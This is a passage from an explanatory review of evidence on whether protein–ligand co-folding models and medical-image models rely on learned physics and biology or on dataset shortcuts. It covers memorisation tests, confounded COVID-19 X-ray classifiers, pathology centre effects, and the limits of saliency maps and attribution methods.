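In the last test, the researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying one, two or three positive charges, which the positively charged pocket should repel. RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved the ligand. When the group had three charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the ligand away but left its other end, the adenine ring, in the pocket. The simulations never found the original pose, but that pose included the tail, so they don't rule out the adenine end staying in the pocket.

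### Is a destroyed pocket a fair test?

A drug programme is unlikely to involve a version of CDK2 with 11 phenylalanines in its pocket, and such a protein might not fold. The models were also trained on structures with bound ligands and had no examples of a ligand failing to bind, so they learned where a ligand goes if it binds. They must always place the ligand somewhere, but they could have placed it elsewhere on the surface or left it in the pocket with low confidence.

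The alignment of related proteins is a more specific problem, because a database search with 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 amino acids changed will find nearly the same relatives as before. Masters and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it as a reason the predictions changed so little, since most of the model's input still describes an ordinary kinase with an ordinary ATP pocket.

The alignment is probably not the whole explanation, though. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that AlphaFold 3 depends on alignments more than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 do. If the alignment alone kept ATP in place, Chai-1 should have responded to packing more than AlphaFold 3, but it responded less. Running the mutants without an alignment, or with the same 11 positions changed in every related sequence, would directly test the alignment's role.

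A chemist who already knows that a molecule binds to a natural protein, and only wants its pose, may never encounter a mutation that makes the rule "put it in the usual pocket" fail. But the claim that a model has learned the physics of binding also applies to mutated proteins, so the rule is a shortcut when that claim is being tested.

The same rule also fails on natural proteins. Some ligands bind at a secondary, or allosteric, site instead of the main pocket, but co-folding models often put them in the main pocket. Walters's blog post *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* describes a study by Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca of 16 proteins, each with one known structure of a ligand in the main pocket and one of a ligand at an allosteric site. Walters repeated the study with Boltz-1, which placed most of the main-pocket ligands correctly but put most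 of the allosteric ones more than 10 Å from their true positions.

All 32 structures had been public since before 2021, so the models had probably trained on the correct answers, and poor recall of individual structures is part of the problem. Walters suggests that the many structures with a ligand in the main pocket outweighed the few with an allosteric ligand. Nittinger and colleagues gave the models two copies of the allosteric ligand, hoping that one would fill the main pocket and the other would go in the correct site. This put about half of the ligands in roughly the right place.

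### Does accuracy depend on similar training examples?

Developers usually test co-folding models on structures published after the training data cutoff. These structures may still closely resemble ones in the training data, because crystallographers often publish complexes nearly identical to earlier ones. Walters found eight such cases in the PoseBusters benchmark.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, measured how much this matters. They ran four models on 2,600 newer complexes and compared each complex with the training data by both ligand and pocket. A prediction counted as a success if the pose was within 2 Å and reproduced the protein–ligand contacts well. All four models did worse on less familiar complexes. Walters, discussing an earlier version of the study, describes the decline as almost linear, with success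 falling noticeably below the usual 80–90% once similarity drops under 80%.

This correlation doesn't prove that the models memorise, since unfamiliar complexes may also be harder for other reasons. Comparing two versions of the same model gives more direct evidence. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, on 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large class of receptors that many drugs target. The receptors came from families missing from the model's training data. Its best-scored pose was within 2.5 Å of the correct one for only 37% of the complexes. They then ran Boltz-2, whose training data included 73 of the 253. Boltz-2 did better overall, but mostly on those 73. On the other 180, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

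*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports a similar result for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Boltz-2 was the most accurate model on a benchmark that overlapped with its training data, but it was slightly less accurate than two older AlphaFold models on complexes with no close match in that data.

However, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and similarity within their own set. Boltz-1x sometimes predicted unfamiliar complexes very accurately and familiar ones badly. The set contained only unfamiliar receptor families, so it may have varied too little to show the trend that Škrinjar and colleagues found.

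Zhang and colleagues also found that Boltz-1x's confidence scores helped distinguish correct poses from wrong ones. When the model put an allosteric ligand in the main pocket, its confidence in the contact between ligand and receptor was consistently below 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. When that confidence was above 0.95, more than three quarters of the poses were correct. The researchers recommend correcting the remaining errors with physics-based software. In the 84 cases where Boltz-1x had found the right pocket but the wrong pose, the software's top five poses included a good one 45 times. Some of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells this software.

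### 557 unpublished complexes

The strongest evidence against simple memorisation comes from a drug project on Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025), in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, had determined hundreds of structures of Mac1 with different ligands and had not published them, so no model could have trained on them. They compared three co-folding models with DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that tries many poses in a fixed protein structure and estimates the energy of each:

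| Method | Poses within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 52% |
| DOCK3.7 | 41% |

AlphaFold 3's error on a ligand had almost no relation to how similar the ligand was to its closest match among those public before training ended. The model placed some ligands within 1 Å even though nothing similar had been available. Boltz-2 had the latest training data, and so potentially the most Mac1 structures to learn from, but it was the least accurate of the three co-folding models.

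The protein was not new, however, because structures of Mac1 bound to up to 326 of the team's molecules had become public before the models' training cutoff. All 557 new ligands bind in the same pocket, and most belong to four chemical families. A model could have learned from the earlier structures where ligands sit in Mac1 and which contacts they usually make, then applied this to new molecules. The result is compatible with that of Škrinjar and colleagues, who counted the similarity of the pocket as well as the ligand, because the pocket here was always the same. The Mac1 study shows that co-folding models can handle new ligands in a well-studied pocket, which is useful because drug projects often make hundreds of molecules for one protein.

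The comparison with docking is also limited because Kim and colleagues docked every ligand into one structure of Mac1, and a peer reviewer pointed out that the choice of structure strongly affects the results. A later version of the study, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, excludes structures in which part of the ligand was poorly resolved and makes the comparison on 489 ligands. AlphaFold 3 put 92% of them in the right part of the pocket, compared with 80% for docking.

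The models did much worse at predicting the protein's own movements. Some ligands hold Mac1 in an "open" state, in which a loop has moved by about 8 Å, and others in a "twisted" state, in which part of the backbone has flipped. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of the 20 open states and 4 of the 19 twisted ones. It also predicted the twisted state for eight ligands that do not cause it. Neighbouring molecules in the crystal may have helped to stabilise some of these states, which may explain some of the missed predictions.

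AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the surrounding protein wrong. If it found the pose by calculating how the atoms fit together, a misplaced loop should have affected the result. In the peer review published with the later version, Kim and colleagues call this "somewhat unsettling" and suggest that the models have learned specific interaction patterns rather than a deeper representation of the physics. For example, many of the ligands contain a group resembling the adenine in Mac1's natural partner, and a model could place that group where adenine usually goes. *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* similarly reports that, in those two protein families, the models adapted the pocket to the ligand but often got the protein's overall state wrong.

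### How tightly a molecule binds

Boltz-2 also predicts binding affinity. For the 202 Mac1 ligands with full potency measurements, its predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured values. They overestimated binding strength, with an average error of about 1.6 kilocalories per mole. After Kim and colleagues corrected them with a straight-line fit, the error fell to about 0.7, compared with 0.93 for predicting the average value for every ligand.

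A harder task is to separate molecules that bind from those that don't. Kim and colleagues used laboratory results for between 506 and 1,293 molecules for each of three other proteins. The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Protein | Docking score | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 0.788 | 0.561 | 0.838 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.765 | 0.605 | 0.681 |
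| Dopamine D4 receptor | about 0.71 | 0.464 | about 0.71 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was barely useful for identifying molecules that bind, which is not surprising, since it estimates only whether a pose is right. Boltz-2 did better than docking on one protein, worse on another and equally well on the third. Docking had originally been used to select these molecules, which Kim and colleagues think gave it an advantage.

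None of these scores shows whether Boltz-2 used the protein. As a simple control, the peer reviewer proposed pairing each molecule with an unrelated protein to see whether the predicted affinity changed. Kim and colleagues declined because they did not see how the result would be relevant to drug discovery. But it would have been an informative deprived baseline. If the predictions had been just as good with the wrong protein, the correlation of 0.6 would reflect only which molecules tend to be potent in general.

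Bret and colleagues tried a version of this control and found that Boltz-2's predictions were insensitive to key mutations and sometimes even to swapping the target for another protein. According to *On the Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model was still very good at separating binders from non-binders, but less precise at ranking molecules by affinity. Wan and colleagues also compared Boltz-2 with physics-based energy calculations for 38,482 molecules. They found only weak to moderate correlations overall, and none among Boltz-2's top 100 candidates. Their reference values were calculated, not measured, so errors in the calculations may explain some of the disagreement.

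*Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (Suenaga and Okimoto, October 2026) found evidence to the contrary. It collected potency measurements for eight human kinases and nine inhibitors. For 57 pairs without mutations, Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured potencies. The best simple baseline, which predicted each inhibitor's average potency on the other kinases, reached 0.53. Boltz-2's predictions therefore reflected which inhibitor suits which kinase, as well as how potent each inhibitor is in general.

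The next test used mutations that make cancers resistant to drugs. The correlation between the predicted and measured changes in potency was 0.72. The T315I mutation in the kinase ABL1 makes the drug dasatinib about 2,100 times less potent, but Boltz-2 predicted a factor of about 63. For ponatinib, which still works against this mutant, the measured factor was about 5 and the predicted one about 3. Boltz-2 got the direction and order of these effects right but greatly underestimated the larger one. Its predictions for the unmutated kinases were also too close to the middle of the range.

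These results may be compatible with those of Bret and colleagues, though they seem to contradict them. The inhibitors are well-known drugs, and the mutations are among the most studied in cancer research. Boltz-2 was trained on a very large collection of published affinity measurements, which may have included some of these pairs or close relatives of them. If so, its predictions could change correctly for a well-known mutation but stay the same for one that nobody had measured. Suenaga and Okimoto's baselines contain only averages, so they don't test for this. A baseline that looked up the most similar molecule and protein in Boltz-2's training data would test for it, and so would a set of mutations measured after its training ended.

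Another result suggests that Boltz-2 does not compute binding affinity from the exact contacts in its predicted structure. Its affinity errors were no larger when its predicted pose was further from the experimental one, although bad poses tended to bias the predictions in one direction.

### Looking inside the models

If a co-folding model used the forces between atoms, its internal activity should contain some detectable trace of them. Finding that trace is complicated because the trunk stores one list of numbers for each amino acid or ligand atom and another for each pair of them. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) condensed the pair information in Boltz-2 and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct both kinds of information from one set of features.

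They compared the features with UniProt, a database in which biologists have labelled parts of proteins. One feature was active at the active sites of certain protein-cutting enzymes, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. Another marked disulfide bonds, which link distant parts of a chain, with a score of 0.79. Of the labels they tested, 29% had a feature that scored at least 0.5.

They also predicted Boltz-2's own affinity values from the features. A weighted sum of 291 of the 16,384 features accounted for about 53% of the variation. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the ligand, not the protein. This fits the suspicion that Boltz-2 relies heavily on the ligand but does not establish it, because by that stage the numbers for a ligand atom may also contain information about the surrounding protein. The researchers could not say what these features represent, since no database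 labels ligands in the same way. They also did not test whether altering a feature changed the predicted affinity.

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, did intervene. They first used linear probes to test what information could be read from each part of the network. The trunk contained both geometry, such as whether an amino acid belongs to a helix, and chemistry, such as which amino acid it is. In the diffusion module, which places the atoms, the geometry was just as readable but the chemistry was less so, with the score for identifying the amino acid falling from 1.00 to 0.66. They report that another group, using sparse autoencoders, found a similar emphasis on geometry in the diffusion modules of Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3.

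This result may not explain why the predicted positions in the destroyed pockets changed less than the chemistry required. The diffusion module receives the trunk's output as it runs, so it may use the chemical information without storing it in a form that a linear probe can read.

The researchers then took the directions that a probe had found and added them to the trunk's activity. Adding the "helix" direction increased the share of helix in the predicted proteins by about 4 percentage points, and the "coil" direction increased coil by about 6. The direction for strands, the other main building block of proteins, had no such effect at any of 13 layers, even though it identified strands well, with an F1 score of 0.78. Strands form by pairing up, so the researchers suspect that the network uses information stored for pairs of amino acids, which they had not altered. Removing the helix direction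 didn't remove helices either, perhaps because the same information was present elsewhere.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, took a different approach and examined the full range of structures that Boltz-2 can generate. Each run starts from different random noise, so Boltz-2 in effect assigns a probability *p*(*s*) to every state *s* of the molecules. Hasyim maps this as a landscape,

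*F*(*s*) = −ln *p*(*s*)

in which likely states are valleys. In a real protein, the corresponding landscape follows from the forces between the atoms, so the two can be compared.

The difficulty is that a state with a probability of one in a million would take about a million runs to find. Hasyim's method starts from one run, changes its noise slightly and accepts the new structure *s*′ in place of the old one *s* with probability

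min{1, exp(*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*′))}

where *V* is a penalty that builds up on states the search has already visited. The penalty drives the search into rare states. Because its size is known, Hasyim can correct for it afterwards and recover the original probabilities.

Boltz-2 assigned far too much probability to the states seen in crystals. Experiments show that chignolin, a tiny protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 gave it a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state. For the kinase Src, Boltz-2 produced only the inactive form, although the parts that fluctuated most in its predictions were largely those that move when the real enzyme becomes active.

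There was also evidence that Boltz-2 does more than recall training examples. EF-Tu, a protein that helps bacteria build other proteins, has a compact form and an open one. Boltz-2 connected the two through a half-open form that does not appear in its training data. One of two standard physical energy models had a minimum at that form, which supports its being real, but the other had no minimum there.

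Hasyim also examined MEK1 with the inhibitor that Masters and colleagues had used as their unfamiliar case. It was no longer unfamiliar, because Boltz-2's training data extend to a later date than those of the models they tested. Boltz-2 assigned a 92% probability to the correct pose and nearly all the rest to a second pose, in which one ring of the inhibitor is turned and its amine group sits in a different place. The energy calculation did not support the second pose. In two thirds of the known structures of MEK1 with ATP or similar molecules, a different polar group sits where the second pose puts the amine, so Boltz-2 may have reproduced the position from those structures.

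To measure memorisation more directly, Hasyim scored every generated pose by its similarity to the nearest training example. The test used three complexes from the benchmark of Škrinjar and colleagues, chosen to cover both familiar and unfamiliar ligands. In the first, the correct pose closely resembled a training example, so either physics or memorisation could have led to it. In the second, Boltz-2 gave a 74% chance to a correct pose that resembled nothing in its training data. In the third, every pose it generated was at least 20 Å from the true position and several times more similar to the training data than the correct pose was.

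## Medical images: shortcuts that heat maps found and missed

Chemists know which parts of a binding site hold a ligand, so they can destroy those parts and predict what should happen. Nobody can list in advance which pixels of a chest X-ray should affect a diagnosis, so researchers who check image models have relied heavily on heat maps of attribution scores. A heat map is more reassuring if it concentrates on the lungs than on a corner of the image. But the way a heat map is calculated can make it misleading, so researchers have had to test the heat maps as well as the models.

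### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. They often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The positive images came from a collection of 408 that other researchers had assembled from scientific papers and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources was therefore a confounder.

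The researchers also built a second dataset of 97,866 X-rays, with infected and uninfected patients from the same region of Spain. They then tested each network on both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Training data | New X-rays from the same sources | The other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

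The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second. The researchers considered some explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler networks lost as much, so the original network's complexity did not explain the drop. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because X-rays in scientific papers might show clearer signs of disease than those of people who merely tested positive.

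Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted the image's edges, arrows drawn on the image, and the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. The style of this letter differed between the sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn one kind of image into a convincing example of another, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the haziness of the lungs, as real disease would, but often changed the letters and borders too. The original networks reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations must have included most of what the networks used. But this test could not show how much the networks relied on the lungs and how much on the letters and borders.

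To test whether the network used the side markers, the researchers edited a pair of X-rays by hand, swapping the markers between them. The network's estimate that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the infected patient, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the diagnosis would not have changed. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, no more than four had as large an effect on either image. The network clearly used the marker, but we can't tell from one pair how often the marker decided the answer.

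Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. In the Spanish data, the beam passed from front to back in 58% of the infected patients' X-rays but in only 5% of the others. A network that recognised only the beam's direction would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on these data, and would do equally well at any hospital with the same proportions. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise the beam's direction and the patient's sex at new hospitals too. They also found similar differences in patients' positioning in both datasets, so shortcuts may explain part of even the 0.76.

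Biecek and colleagues cite this case as a failure that heat maps might have caught. That is plausible, but DeGrave and colleagues already had a reason to look outside the lungs because they knew how the datasets were assembled. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing a network's data had a large effect, while changing its design had little. The researchers recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

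### Reading mutations from tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by staining thin slices of tissue and examining them under a microscope. They normally need a separate laboratory test to find out whether a tumour has a particular mutation. Researchers have trained networks to infer such molecular traits from scans of the stained tissue, which would be quicker and cheaper.

Molecular traits tend to occur together, so a model can predict one by recognising another. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF are common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that the mutation occurs in 100 of these and in 40 of the other 800. A model that recognised only MSI would predict the mutation with an AUROC of 0.80 across all the tumours. Among the 200 with MSI, it would give every tumour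 the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern across several cancers, datasets and types of model. They found that traits in the training data were strongly linked, and that the models' accuracy varied substantially with the status of the linked traits. According to CLP Magazine, models often predicted BRAF status from MSI and other cues. Their accuracy fell substantially when they were tested only on tumours with MSI, or only on high-grade breast cancers, whose cells look the most abnormal.

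Some of that fall may have occurred because tumours of the same grade resemble one another, which may make them harder to tell apart even for a model that uses the right signs. MSI is also a real property of the tumour, unlike an arrow on an X-ray, and a model that uses it could fairly estimate how many patients in a similar group have the mutation. But relying on MSI is a shortcut if the model is supposed to detect the mutation itself, and a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether a particular patient's tumour has the mutation. The University of Warwick, where Dawood did the work, advises against treating these tools as replacements for molecular tests until evaluation standards improve.

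A model can also look wrong because of its labels. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that studies define MSI by different laboratory tests, which sometimes disagree for biological reasons. The model's answer may match one test while the label comes from another.

### Recognising the hospital

Hospitals also stain, cut and scan tissue differently. If they treat different mixes of patients, a slide's appearance becomes a confounder. The protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, describes this risk in its own data, where the proportions of tumour grades varied by site and scanner.

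Many groups now start from a pathology foundation model, which turns a slide into a list of numbers that a smaller classifier can use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) tested ten of these models and found that the medical centre was easier to predict from the numbers than the type of tissue or cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for prostate-cancer models, reports that predictions of the centre were right 93–99% of the time for nine of the ten. Only Virchow2 had a "robustness index" above 1, which means that biological features outweighed those of the centre.

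De Jong and colleagues also found evidence that information about the centre affects diagnoses. When classifiers built on these models got the type of cancer wrong, it was because they confused the image with images of other classes from the same centre.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 foundation models, whose robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, with none fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. The researchers tried adjusting the slides' colours to a common standard and statistically removing differences between centres from the models' output. Even together, these steps only reduced the loss of accuracy at other centres.

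Another approach penalises a network during training if its internal activity reveals where an image came from. The colorectal review reports that Bustos and colleagues used a method of this kind to make their network rely less on an image's source. But DeGrave and colleagues explain that this can't fix a dataset like the first COVID-19 one. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, removing all information about the source also removes the information needed to tell positive images from negative ones.

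### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Foundation models can learn shortcuts even though they usually train on images without diagnosis labels, and so have no diagnosis to predict. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found shortcuts in several of these models, including PubMedCLIP, which learned by matching medical images with their captions.

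They trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's output, using X-rays from the same American hospital and online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. It was right 88.6% of the time on a balanced test set and gave false alarms for 14% of the 70 uninfected patients, or about ten people. All of them were among the 25 uninfected patients from the online collection, a false alarm rate of 40%, compared with zero for the 45 from the hospital, a difference that the overall score doesn't show.

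Ordinary attribution explains a prediction, but PubMedCLIP doesn't predict a diagnosis. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why it represented two images as similar. If Φ(*x*) is the list of numbers that the model produces for image *x*, the similarity of two images is

*y* = Φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*′)

that is, the sum of the products of matching numbers. Their method, BiLRP, works backwards through the network and divides *y* among pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of infected patients, much of the similarity came from lettering that appeared on both X-rays. The analysis required neither the diagnoses nor the sources of the images.

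The researchers attribute such shortcuts more to the method of training than to the data. Lettering in an image often helps a model match the image with its caption, so a model trained on that task learns to represent lettering. The general-purpose model CLIP, which also learned from captions, behaved the same way. A classifier built on CLIP identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. Two models that had learned without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, lost almost no accuracy in this test.

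SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. They had learned to recognise two crops of the same photograph as related, which they could do using only a person in the middle of the picture. BiLRP showed that the similarity they found between pictures of people with fish came from the people. When the researchers tested only on pictures that contained people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy at naming the fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

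BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, warns that such a flaw can pass to every specialised model built on the same foundation. The harm depends on the later task. A classifier can learn to ignore lettering if its own training images include equally marked X-rays of healthy and sick patients. But it can't recover a detail the foundation model discarded, however good its own data are.

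Kauffmann and colleagues therefore tried to repair the foundation model itself, CLIP, by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. They did not report the same repair for PubMedCLIP, so it is still unknown whether the repair would help with X-rays.

The researchers also examined models that look for defects in manufactured products. One simple model compares a photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of flawless products. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the real defects. The researchers found that very fine detail across the whole image also contributed to the scores only after they separated the contributions of coarse and fine detail. They then switched to image-shrinking software that smooths the photographs properly. The share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images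 had improved. Blurring the images before they reached the model restored nearly all of its accuracy.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In most of these cases, nobody could be sure what the model relied on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed that uncertainty in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts themselves. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate the age group. They also tested stripes and blurred backgrounds as shortcuts, and used knee X-rays and pictures of dogs as well as hand X-rays.

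A network counted as flawed if adding the planted signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them to the matching class. It counted as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. The researchers then compared heat maps from flawed and sound networks, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

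| Method | Flawed network's map compared with the tag alone | Sound network's map compared with the tag alone | The two networks' maps compared, on images without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network ignored it. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew about it.

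The last column represents a user who doesn't suspect the tag and examines only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. By their rule of thumb, however, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods produced rather different maps for the two networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, argues that some methods may be able to reveal an unknown one. But a user rarely has a network without the shortcut for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show what caused it.

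Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept testing (TCAV), the user supplies examples of something, such as a tag, and the method measures how strongly the predictions depend on it. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. However, the user has to think to test for a tag. The other method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Images with the shortcut ranked higher for the flawed network, but the user had to start from an image that contained the shortcut.

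Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
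| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept testing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept testing rejected the flawed model. People who had heat maps or concept testing but no warning rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, while people who had neither an explanation nor a warning rated the two equally. The explanations alone seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough to stop anyone from using the flawed model.

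### Heat maps from a network that has learned nothing

A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. For example, the gradient of the simple function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so an explanation that uses the gradient changes when the weights do. In a second check, the researchers train a network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

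*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed. This may help explain the planted-tag results. A method that mainly traces sharp edges would highlight a tag clearly whether or not the network used it, and guided backpropagation scored highest in both cases.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the check depends on the images and the task. In one experiment, each picture contained a digit and a shape, and the researchers trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Maps from plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network, so both methods passed. A method that fails on other images therefore isn't necessarily unreliable in general. Passing doesn't prove that a method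 is reliable either, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what the network uses.

### What an attribution of zero can mean

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear, two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if its attributions for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties.

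A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose it converts a reading *x* between 0 and 10 into a risk score, and the comparison cases are spread evenly over that range. By completeness, the attribution is the score for this patient minus the average score. For a patient with a reading of 5, four possible models give:

| Risk score | Score at 5 | Average score | Attribution | Effect of a slightly higher reading |
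|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | None |
| 10*x*% | 50% | 50% | 0 | Risk rises |
| (100 − 10*x*)% | 50% | 50% | 0 | Risk falls |
| 50% between 4 and 6, otherwise 0% | 50% | 10% | +40 points | None |

Each attribution is a correct comparison of the patient with the average, but users often want to know what would happen if the input changed. A reading with an attribution of zero may raise the risk, lower it or have no effect, and small changes to a reading with a large attribution may have no effect.

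Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with any model flexible enough to bend in the right places, which includes ordinary neural networks. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model responds to an input. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, each for the least favourable model. Then

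specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit. The theorem concerns guarantees, so attribution may still work well for the models people train in practice. The researchers tested this on eight datasets, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests covered only single pixels, though, and a whole side marker might be easier to judge.

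The theorem is also relevant to the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues. They drew their heat maps with an averaged form of Integrated Gradients, and wrote that such methods are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The guarantee holds for a pixel that can never affect the output, but in the second model in the table, an important input has an attribution of zero. Their conclusion about the side markers is still supported because they also swapped the markers and measured the effect.

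Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same approach, which is to change the input repeatedly and record the output. If a model's output can't change faster than its input by more than a factor *L*, then *n* random changes of up to δ will reveal an effect of size ε with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five trials detect the effect of one input 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten pixels that may act together, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 trials are needed, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The method is therefore practical for testing a suspected marker but not for searching a whole X-ray for an unknown one.

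Researchers can look for possible shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each examine one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate infected from uninfected patients using only that property, the property is available as a shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness is similar to the blurred background that was hard to reveal with any of the heat map methods. But this approach can find only the properties that researchers choose to test, and it tests the dataset rather than a model. To learn whether a particular model uses sharpness, someone still has to alter the sharpness of the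 images.

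## Cell and genome models: which biology they hold and which they lack

Biologists have labelled many parts of proteins and genomes, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules. Researchers can compare these labels with the features they find inside a biological model. They can also switch off a gene in living cells and check whether a model predicts the effect. Protein and genome models have done well in comparisons with the labels, while cell models have done poorly at predicting the effects of switching off genes.

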